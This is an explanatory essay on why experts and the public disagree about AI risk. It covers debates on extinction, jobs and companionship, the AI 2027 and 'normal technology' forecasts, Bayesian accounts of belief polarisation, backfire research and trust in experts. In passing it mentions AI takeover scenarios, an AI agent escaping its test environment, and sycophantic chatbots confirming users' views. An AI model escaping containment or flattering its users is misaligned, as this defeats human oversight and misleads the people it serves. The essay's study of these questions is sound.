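| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
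| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI impossible to control, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will develop and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects gradual improvement, with good systems defending people against bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and he thinks a single failure could be final.

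The dispute over jobs is even more about the future, and forecasts make up nearly half of its roots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Altman thinks the transition will leave society richer and is no cause for alarm, while Dalio thinks the gains will go to a few and the harm will persist without a plan. Many of these arguments depend on whether AI, which does mental work, will affect jobs as earlier machines did, destroying some and creating others.

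The third topic is the risk to human relationships, for example from people turning to chatbots for company. (The paper abbreviates it to "S-risk", which elsewhere means the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.) Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, says that conversation with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he thinks contact with real people is better. Only a quarter of the opposing pairs on this topic contradicted each other. Disputes about values and definitions were more common than expected, as one would expect when people argue over what counts as a real friendship. But neither excess is statistically significant, and there were just 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

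Factual disputes are rare partly because speakers often choose facts that nobody will challenge. Yampolskiy, for instance, remarks that a perpetual motion machine is impossible, which counts as a factual premise although no optimist would deny it. Comparing the number of disputes with the number of premises therefore overstates how remarkable the factual agreement is. The contrast between the three topics depends less on this comparison, so it is the more reliable finding.

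Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments that language models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. But they checked them against summaries that models had also written, so they could not catch anything a summary had left out or distorted. The models also had to guess 42.5% of the value premises because the speakers had left them unstated. The guests of one podcast, whose host likes technical questions, are also a poor sample of experts. Scholars who study discrimination or labour might disagree about quite different things.

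### Two rival forecasts with common ground

Two widely read publications from April 2025 show how much people on opposite sides of the AI debate can agree on. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, improve themselves within months and, in one ending, kill everyone. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades because businesses and institutions change slowly.

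That November, members of the two teams published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agree on. Both sides think that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems. They want companies to be transparent and governments to build the expertise to follow what companies do. Both accept that highly capable general AI may not arrive this decade. They also agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until such systems exist, and would stop being one if companies built and deployed them soon.

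This last agreement resembles the nearly perfect crux. The two teams agree on much of what would follow from very capable AI and differ mainly on whether it will arrive soon, so events should narrow their dispute more easily than the one between Blake and Yael. The comparison is limited, though, because the joint essay lists what the two teams could agree to publish and, unlike the forecasters, neither team gave probabilities.

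### Who has to prove what?

The fourth explanation was that the groups see the world differently. Rosenberg and colleagues report that sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

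These starting points lead to very different numbers even when people reason in the same way. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance. Multiplying the five gives a risk of about 0.1%. Suppose a concerned participant thinks survival requires five independent safeguards to hold, each with a 94% chance. All five hold about 73% of the time, which leaves a risk of about 27%. These figures are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' medians. Both calculations are correct, and the two people disagree about which outcome needs the long list of conditions.

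In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin described disputes that argument can't settle. He thought people can argue productively only if they share many beliefs and accept the same ways of settling questions. A disagreement is deep when it concerns those foundations, however heated the dispute or stubborn the people involved. One of his examples was abortion, where opponents may accept the same biology and still differ on whether a fetus is a person.

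One possible reason is that experts disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Sceptics think the historical record should stand until someone shows that AI is an exception, whereas concerned experts think a technology without precedent should not get the benefit of that record. Each side discounts the kind of evidence that best supports the other. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group's long arguments may follow from its position. Someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while someone who doubts it can just point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another commenter replied that this doesn't make the long arguments any more reliable, since most long arguments about the future turn out wrong.

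That reply also suggests why the disagreement may not be deep in Fogelin's sense. How often many-step arguments about technology prove right is a question of fact. Researchers could collect old arguments, check them, and compare their record with that of forecasts that assumed little would change. The institute proposes studying whether trust in theoretical arguments correlates with accuracy. The participants also used probabilities, agreed on most of the relevant facts, and thought that dangerous abilities in AI would be bad news. The philosopher Richard Feldman (2005) objected to Fogelin more generally that when neither side can show its starting point is better, both can rationally suspend judgement, so the question of what to believe has a rational answer even if neither side wins the argument.

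Suspending judgement doesn't settle what to do, and part of the argument over the burden of proof is about action. *Big bang, low bar* criticises those who dismiss the risk of extinction as hypothetical, and argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* makes a similar criticism of scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, who had defended an experiment by arguing that any risk of catastrophe was small or no worse than natural risks. But it also warns of the opposite mistake, sometimes called Pascal's mugging, of acting on any story with high enough stakes, however unlikely it is. Avoiding this mistake requires some reason to think that the probability is above a certain minimum.

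The 22 participants may have disagreed less about what to do than about the probabilities. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity. A regulator who thinks a disastrous release is 99 times as bad as a needless delay would hold a system back if the risk of disaster were above 1%. However, the median sceptic's forecast of 0.12% is well below that threshold.

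### Do experts have proxy concerns too?

These studies are evidence that experts argue about the danger itself, but they differ in strength. Koçak and colleagues say that they analysed the reasoning people express and make no claim about motives. A guest who privately cares most about his company, or about his dislike of Silicon Valley, will still talk about capabilities and control on a technical podcast, much as the objectors at Windscale talked about radiation doses. The small share of disputes over values therefore doesn't show whether some guests had proxy concerns.

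The collaboration is better evidence because its participants had to say what would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 2% if experts accepted a solution to alignment. Someone whose fear of AI was really anger at corporate power would have no reason to worry less after such a solution, because the same companies would still own the technology. The sceptics' median would rise tenfold if evaluators found dangerous abilities, which is hard to reconcile with holding a view only to protect an interest. However, participants were only saying how they would react, and people don't always react as they say they will.

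Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how much of the disagreement comes from explicit arguments and how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words or from motives unrelated to the truth. Each group would learn most from its own side, which looks like cultural cognition. The researchers think it more likely that participants expect trusted colleagues to have good reasons for changing their minds, but they could not separate the two explanations. Karger and colleagues argue that how little the 2022 forecasters changed their views makes more sense if they were looking for evidence to confirm those views, since nobody will check a forecast for 2100 in time to affect the forecaster's reputation. The specialists most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future.

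One commenter on the institute's summary thought safety researchers were more tempted to bias their forecasts than superforecasters were. If the safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising his estimate to 2%. But superforecasters have a reputation for sober judgement, which a prediction of doom could damage. The institute also noticed that the sceptics answered more promptly and spent longer on each question, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned were more open to new experiences. If personality does affect forecasts, it would be a cause of disagreement unrelated to the evidence. It would not be a proxy concern, though, because the forecasts would not be expressing some other worry.

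The findings therefore count against the proxy explanation for these experts, at least for the concerns about work and corporate power that people most often suspect. They don't show that the explanation holds for everyone else, since lay people can disagree because they trust different experts, without any hidden grievance. A survey could ask lay people the questions that the 22 participants answered and count how many would worry just as much if alignment were solved.

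## How can the same evidence drive reasonable people apart?

In April 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, repeated his warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis", just after his company unveiled a model so powerful that the company let only a few partners use it. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). The same warning may make someone who takes Amodei at his word more worried and someone who agrees with Altman less worried. Probability theory can show whether both reactions make sense.

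### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the probability of a claim when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. The rule is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

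The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence makes the claim more probable if the ratio is above 1 and less probable if it is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, as with the praise of Kahane's doting mother, the evidence doesn't change the probability.

Suppose an AI company warns that its own product is dangerous. Hannah and Omar both start at 30% that the danger is real, but they disagree about the company. An honest company nearly always warns of a real danger and seldom of an imaginary one. A self-serving company would rather stay quiet about a real danger, but it likes to advertise a harmless product as frighteningly powerful. These invented figures express the difference:

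| Type of company | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-serving | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Hannah and Omar both start out 30% sure that the danger is real. They also agree that an honest company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't, while a dishonest one would do so with probability 0.5 if it is real and 0.8 if it isn't. Hannah is 90% sure that the company is honest. For her, the chance of a warning is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 if the danger is real, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 5.1, so a warning raises her odds from 0.43 to 2.17, a probability of 68%. Omar is only 10% sure that the company is honest. For him, the chances of a warning are 0.54 and 0.73, the ratio is 0.74, and his estimate falls to 24%. Both did the sums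 correctly, but the same warning left them 44 points apart.

| | Hannah | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, before | 30% | 30% |
| Danger, after a warning | 68% | 24% |
| Danger, if the company had said nothing | 7% | 42% |
| Company is honest, before | 90% | 10% |
| Company is honest, after a warning | 81% | 5% |
| Danger, after a second warning | 82% | 19% |

Omar is taking the warning into account. He expects a self-serving company to hide real dangers, so silence would have worried him. With these figures, a warning raises the risk estimate of anyone who thinks the company is more than 27% likely to be honest, and lowers everyone else's.

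The warning also makes Hannah and Omar trust the company less. Both thought the danger unlikely, so they expected an honest company to say nothing. They put the chance of a warning at 34% from an honest company and 71% from a self-serving one, so the warning suggests self-interest to them. Someone who already put the chance of danger above 64% would trust the company more after hearing it. Fortune (2026) describes something similar in a commentary on Anthropic. Engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors took Amodei's warnings as a sign of diligence, but they would arguably have trusted the company's motives anyway.

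Because Hannah now trusts the company less, its next warning takes her only to 82%, instead of the 92% or so it would have reached if her trust had stayed at 90%. Omar drops further, to 19%. Enough warnings would eventually persuade him, since honest companies warn of real dangers slightly more reliably than self-serving ones issue warnings as advertising. But it would take 26 independent warnings to bring him above 50%, and the same executive repeating a warning in several interviews doesn't make it several independent warnings.

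If Hannah and Omar were each 90% sure that an outside laboratory was honest, its warning would raise both their estimates of the danger from 30% to 68%. They disagreed because they trusted the company to different degrees. Omar's doubt need not be a proxy concern, since he is using his opinion of the company to estimate the danger. But he may have arrived at his 10% because he dislikes rich executives, and Bayes' rule cannot correct that.

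Amodei denies that warnings are the main reason for the public's poor opinion of AI. In a reply that Willison (2026) published in August, he calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, with causes going back decades. He and his critics could both be partly right. In the example, existing distrust determines how people interpret the first warning, and the warning then increases distrust among people who weren't already worried.

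### When opposite reactions are reasonable

Belief polarisation means that two people's beliefs move further apart after they see the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can happen without bad reasoning, though psychologists had long treated it as a sure sign of it. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice becomes surer that Smith is the better player and Bob becomes surer that Jones is.

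Jern's team worked out that two people who agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis must shift their beliefs in the same direction, whatever they believed beforehand. Their beliefs can move apart only if they disagree about some further fact that also affects the evidence, such as who has the white pieces or whether a company is honest. When the researchers generated such situations at random on a computer, between 5% and 12% produced polarisation, depending on the set-up.

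The further fact can be a broad view of how technology fails. In a 1991 study by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became surer that it was not. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect breakdowns even at a safe plant and judge it by whether the staff contain them, while opponents think a safe plant wouldn't break down. People could divide in the same way over an AI agent that escapes its test environment before engineers stop it.

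This defence of polarisation does not cover polarisation that people can predict. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on the standard Bayesian assumptions, predictable polarisation is irrational, however much people's background beliefs or trust in sources differ. This follows from the rule that Rosenberg's forecasters had to follow, that a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. Omar can reasonably become less worried after a warning because silence would have made him more worried. But if he knows today that a year of news about AI will leave him more dismissive whatever it contains, he is not reasoning by Bayes' rule. Dorst accepts that people do polarise predictably and thinks this can still be rational, but he has to give up the standard assumptions to defend that view.

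### Evidence that people reason towards what they want

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a biased way to reach a conclusion one wants to be true. Cultural cognition is one form of it, in which people want to agree with their group. The best-known evidence comes from *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, followed by details, criticisms and replies.

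The students thought that the study they agreed with was better done and more convincing. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters reported moving an average of 1.5 points towards the death penalty, and opponents reported moving an average of 1.7 points against it. At first, after reading only a study's result, both groups reported moving in the direction it pointed. Opponents reported moving away from the conclusion of the study that favoured the death penalty once they had read its details and criticisms of it.

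In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, 1996) found a likely mechanism. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, produced more objections to them and therefore judged them weaker. Such scrutiny is sometimes reasonable, since a study that reports a herbal cure for cancer deserves a harder look than one that finds no effect. Lord and colleagues accepted this. They thought the mistake comes when a supporter of the death penalty discounts an unwelcome study because she believes in deterrence, and then counts the remaining evidence as new support for that belief.

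### Why experiments struggle to tell the two apart

Jern's team showed that even this step can follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder but only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Both assume that when the experts' consensus is right, a study finds the truth 90% of the time, and that when the consensus is wrong, the researchers' bias makes the study right only half the time.

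Alice and Bob each read one study for deterrence and one against. The chance of getting that pair is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the consensus is right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is wrong, so the contradictory studies are evidence that the consensus is wrong. Because each thinks the consensus favors the other side, Alice's estimate rises from 80% to 88% and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%. Their views move further apart, as the Stanford students said theirs did, even though neither is motivated by a wish to be right.

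Jern and colleagues do not claim that the students reasoned like this, but the experiment can't rule it out, because nobody asked what the students assumed about researchers. To control the assumptions, they ran their own online experiment with 417 people, about invented diseases that nobody has strong feelings about. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. For some, the chart made one result look like a fluke, so by Bayes' rule they should have become surer of their first judgement. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of this group became surer, against 22% in a control group whose two results should have cancelled out. But when the researchers left that question out, the most common response was to become less sure.

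One way to separate bias from sound reasoning is to check whether a person's belief grows stronger whatever the evidence shows. Jern's team describe a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of assumptions makes that rational. Researchers could test reactions to AI warnings in the same way. They could ask people how likely honest and self-serving companies are to issue warnings and reassurances, then show half of them a warning and half a reassurance. Someone who takes the warning as advertising should find the reassurance a little worrying. If dismissive people became more dismissive after either message, distrust of the companies could not justify their reaction.

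Another way is to fix the reliability of the evidence in advance, for example by telling people that a report on how they did in a test is right three times in four. The right answer can then be calculated. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) cites several experiments which found that people sometimes give more weight to good news than to bad. This is evidence of motivated reasoning, but it mostly concerns people's opinions of themselves, where the motive is unusually strong.

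Theorists have also begun to separate effects that psychologists group together as "confirmation bias". *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models people who only partly trust their information. The Stanford students drew support from balanced evidence, but people with strong prior beliefs in this model can update in favour of what they already think without doing so. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of opinion on climate change, fits models like Jern's to experimental data to identify which beliefs contribute to polarisation.

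The Stanford experiment also lacked a comparison group, because all 48 students read both studies. And the students judged how much their own views had changed, which people do badly. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people and the same materials. Supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 2.6 points towards it and opponents 3.1 points against it, an even bigger split than in 1979. But Guess and Coppock report that no replication has found polarisation when it measured opinions before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed. One of these replications, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that people occasionally moved from a moderate position to an extreme one.

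### The backfire effect and its failed replications

The backfire effect is a stronger claim than polarisation, since it holds that a correction can strengthen the belief it contradicts. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. The finding spread widely and seemed to show that correcting people was useless or even counterproductive.

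Later, larger experiments did not support the backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, showed more than 10,100 people corrections of misleading claims by politicians. They tested 52 issues, chosen because backfire seemed most likely on them, and found none. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections clearly moved liberals towards the facts on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. Poynter (2016) reports that an earlier version of the work, on 36 issues, found backfire only on the claim about Iraqi weapons, and that it disappeared when the researchers phrased the correction more simply.

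Guess and Coppock ran three experiments with the comparison groups that the 1979 Stanford study lacked. They gave people information for one side, information for the other, or something neutral or mixed. In June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando, they showed 2,122 Americans invented research on gun control. The second experiment, with 1,169 people, used videos for or against a higher minimum wage. The third, with 686, used reports on the death penalty adapted from the Stanford study. The last two counts are the corrected figures from the article's *Errata*. Of the 24 effects they estimated, 23 were in the direction of the information, and 11 of those were statistically significant.

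Guess and Coppock acknowledge that they measured averages within groups, which can hide a few people who moved away from the evidence. The gun control information also barely changed people's policy preferences, perhaps because the debate was at its height. Still, if backfire were common, it should have appeared among the people most opposed to what they read, and it didn't.

The corrections in this research mostly came from sources with no obvious stake, such as academic studies. Omar's estimate fell because he gave the company less than a 27% chance of being honest and had a specific idea of how it would deceive him. The rarity of backfire suggests that few people distrust ordinary research that deeply. It is weaker evidence about how much people distrust a company's statements on its own product, where suspicion has a better basis.

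### Why the gap lasts

Evidence can move everyone in the direction it supports and still leave them nearly as far apart as before. Guess and Coppock asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the death penalty reduces crime. Their estimates imply that opponents of the death penalty who had read two reports in favour of deterrence averaged about 3.2, while supporters who had read two reports against it averaged about 4.4. Although both groups had moved toward the evidence they read, the supporters still believed in deterrence more than the opponents did.

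Bayes' rule can even widen the gap between two people who agree completely about the evidence. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and another at 60%, and both learn something that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The first rises to about 10% and the second to 75%, so the gap grows from 55 points to 65. Ten independent findings of this strength would take both above 98%. Whether the two converge depends on how much independent evidence there is, and much of the evidence on whether AI will escape human control comes from the same few companies.

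People can also accept new evidence without changing their opinion. In Guess and Coppock's experiment, each report that the death penalty deters crime raised opponents' belief in deterrence by 0.31 points but their support for the death penalty by only 0.07, which could be due to chance. Most opponents evidently had other reasons for their view, such as the belief that the state should not kill people.

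### Experiments on AI

Few experiments have tested how people revise their views of AI risk. The headlines Hoes and Gilardi showed participants made them more worried about catastrophe, as one would expect if people take what they read roughly at face value. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event in March. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

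Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. People had arrived with similar estimates whatever their familiarity with the arguments, and hearing the same talk moved them apart. This can happen without motivated reasoning, because an argument gives little new evidence to someone who has already heard it. But the survey, like the Stanford study, had no comparison group. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, some may have felt that they ought to seem persuaded, and two experts are too few to show a trend.

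Severin Field randomly assigned each AI expert in his survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, one of four readings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of alignment, an older essay by the technologist Bill Joy on the dangers of other technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. None of the readings significantly changed the experts' beliefs. With 111 people split four ways, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, though the result agrees with what the experts at Harvard did.

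AI systems are also becoming a source of evidence. A chatbot that flatters its users might confirm whatever they already think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites a 2026 experiment by Batista and Griffiths in which AI use seemed to heighten confirmation bias on a classic reasoning task, though the paper's own results were more reassuring.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether chatbots could do the opposite. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical views, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. In others two advisers argued against each other.

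When two advisers argued opposite sides, accuracy rose by the same amount in both groups, from 64% to 71% in the mainstream group and from 62% to 69% among the sceptics. With one adviser, the sceptics improved by five points and the mainstream group got worse by more than seven, often because the adviser talked them out of a correct answer. The sceptics gained slightly more from two advisers than from one, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers could also check every claim in scientific journals, which isn't possible with forecasts about AI.

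## How does communication affect trust in experts?

Most people who hear a claim about AI cannot check it. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* points out that scientists who ask the public to act on a finding seldom share their data and code, so people have to decide whether to trust the scientists' methods and institutions. Whether the same company warning made Hannah or Omar more worried depended on their trust, but the example took that trust as given. Researchers have also studied where trust comes from and whether experts can change it by what they say.

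### What trust in an expert consists of

Psychologists usually divide trust in an expert into three judgements, about her competence, her honesty, and whether she shares her listeners' values. An expert can be trusted on one of these and not on another. The head of an AI laboratory may understand her system better than anyone and still hide a bad test result. Or she may report every result faithfully but hope that machines will one day do most of the work, which many of her listeners would hate.

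The psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist use "trust" for judgements about someone's values and "confidence" for expectations based on their past record. They argue that people interpret the record in light of the values, so they see the same accident as bad luck at a company they feel close to and as carelessness at one they don't. If so, a laboratory that responds to distrust by listing its technical achievements will do little to win over people who doubt its aims.

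### Does distrust cause fear, or fear cause distrust?

People who distrust the managers of a technology usually also think the technology is dangerous. Siegrist (2000) proposed that trust in the institutions behind a technology leads people to see less risk and more benefit in it, and so to accept it. The answers of 1,001 Swiss citizens surveyed about gene technology fitted this explanation very well.

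People's general feeling about a technology may also shape their trust in its regulators. Someone who dislikes the idea of altering genes may for that reason rate the risk high, the benefit low and the regulators untrustworthy. This extends the affect heuristic from judgments of risk and benefit to trust. Suppose positive feeling has a correlation of 0.7 with trust and −0.7 with perceived risk, and nothing else connects trust and perceived risk. Their correlation will then be 0.7 × −0.7, or −0.49. A researcher who sees only that figure could easily conclude that distrust makes people see more risk. A survey that also measures the feeling can compare the two explanations, because trust and perceived risk would be uncorrelated among people who feel the same way.

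*Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) analysed three sets of British data on GM food. It concluded that people's trust in regulators mostly reflected how acceptable they already found GM food, and that a general feeling about GM food explained much of the link between perceived risk, perceived benefit and trust. If that is right, winning trust first may not calm a dispute. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether trust or acceptance came first, and people's answers about whether GM food is acceptable may already include their views on who runs it.

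Each account may hold for different people. Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 students about 25 hazards. Trust in the authorities correlated strongly with perceived risk for hazards the students knew little about, but not significantly for hazards they knew well. Very few members of the public know much about how AI systems behave in safety tests, so their trust in the people who run the tests could matter a good deal. By 2003, though, Britons had had years to form feelings about GM food, and many people now have settled feelings about AI.

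Whether distrust of AI companies is a proxy concern depends on what comes first. If the distrust comes first, people are judging the source, as Omar did. If dislike of AI comes first and produces both the distrust and the fear, then the distrust is another way of expressing that dislike, and a more honest company would change little.

### Easier to lose than to win

Slovic claimed in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The bad news had far more effect. He argued that this happens partly because accidents and lies are definite events that make the news, while a year without an accident is not reported. He added that people find sources of bad news more credible, and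 that people who distrust someone avoid the contact that might restore their trust.

The only piece of good news with a strong effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have the legal authority to shut it down. This transferred power to the board, and no statement from the managers had nearly as much effect.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) repeated the exercise with GM food and about 400 British people. Bad news again counted for more on average. But most of the sample already disliked GM food, and supporters and opponents each gave more weight to the news that suited them. Among people with no strong view, bad news still counted for more. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that this imbalance was also weaker for drug companies than for nuclear power, and weaker for news about a firm's general policies than for news about particular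 events. Slovic's principle therefore holds best when the technology is frightening, the news is about a specific failure, and the audience hasn't made up its mind. A report that an AI agent escaped its test environment would meet all three conditions if the reader seldom thinks about AI.

### Telling people what experts agree on

A consensus message tells people what share of experts agree on a finding. The usual example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to read this message, a longer one, or a control message. The longer one added that 88% of the experts surveyed called climate change a crisis. Before reading a message, 72% of participants estimated the agreement at below 97%, and the average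 estimate was 12 points too low.

The team reported effects as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The 97% message raised people's estimate of the agreement by 0.47, which means that about 68% of the control group gave a lower estimate than the average person who had read the message. Its effect on their own beliefs was much smaller:

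| What the 97% message changed | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. People learned what scientists think but hardly changed what they wanted governments to do. The sentence about a crisis did not increase belief, worry or support for action.

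The researchers expected the message to work better on people who trusted climate scientists. Instead, it worked better on those who trusted them less, and slightly better on the political right, because these people started with lower estimates and had more room to raise them. Distrust therefore did not lead people to reject the message outright, though a distrustful person can more easily accept that 97% of scientists hold a view than accept the view itself. The sample was also unusual, since participants volunteered online and 68% had a degree.

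*Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found that Americans gave higher estimates of scientific agreement on climate change after reading a number than after reading a statement without one. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some people were told that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that only 63% did, with similar pairs of messages for GM food. People's beliefs followed the level of agreement they perceived. Reporting the level of agreement therefore doesn't help campaigners when experts are divided, unless they are willing to mislead people.

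### Stating uncertainty

Scientists often fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed, while others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same with the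 range as without it (4.58 and 4.55) but lower with the verbal statement (4.19).

Across the four experiments, giving a range with a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and adding a verbal hedge such as "somewhat higher or lower" lowered it by 0.55. The range had practically no effect on trust in the source, while the hedge lowered it by 0.21. Perhaps a range shows that somebody has measured the uncertainty, whereas a verbal hedge leaves readers to guess how large it is. The fourth experiment used figures on immigration, an issue that divides the British public. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less in every condition, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

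On the BBC website, 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Those who also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain but trusted it just as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues later ran an experiment on Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Their paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), reports that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source.

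An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes Branden Johnson and Slovic's studies of environmental health risks, in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These experiments concerned facts that someone could in principle have counted, and most of the ranges were modest. A forecast of AI catastrophe that runs from 0.1% to 25% has a much wider range and concerns something nobody can count. People might reasonably conclude from such a range that nobody knows, and have less trust in the forecasters' ability to predict while still thinking them honest.

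### Admitting drawbacks

Admitting that a product has drawbacks is a bigger concession than admitting doubt about a number. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues studied such admissions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes their experiments, which were registered in advance and had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans. Some read open descriptions of a vaccine's good or bad features, and others read vague reassurance.

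In experiments, openness about a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing either, and it left them with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Health officials therefore can't avoid the harmful effects of an unwelcome fact by being vague about it. The experiments provide little evidence on whether the extra trust would later persuade people to accept a better vaccine.

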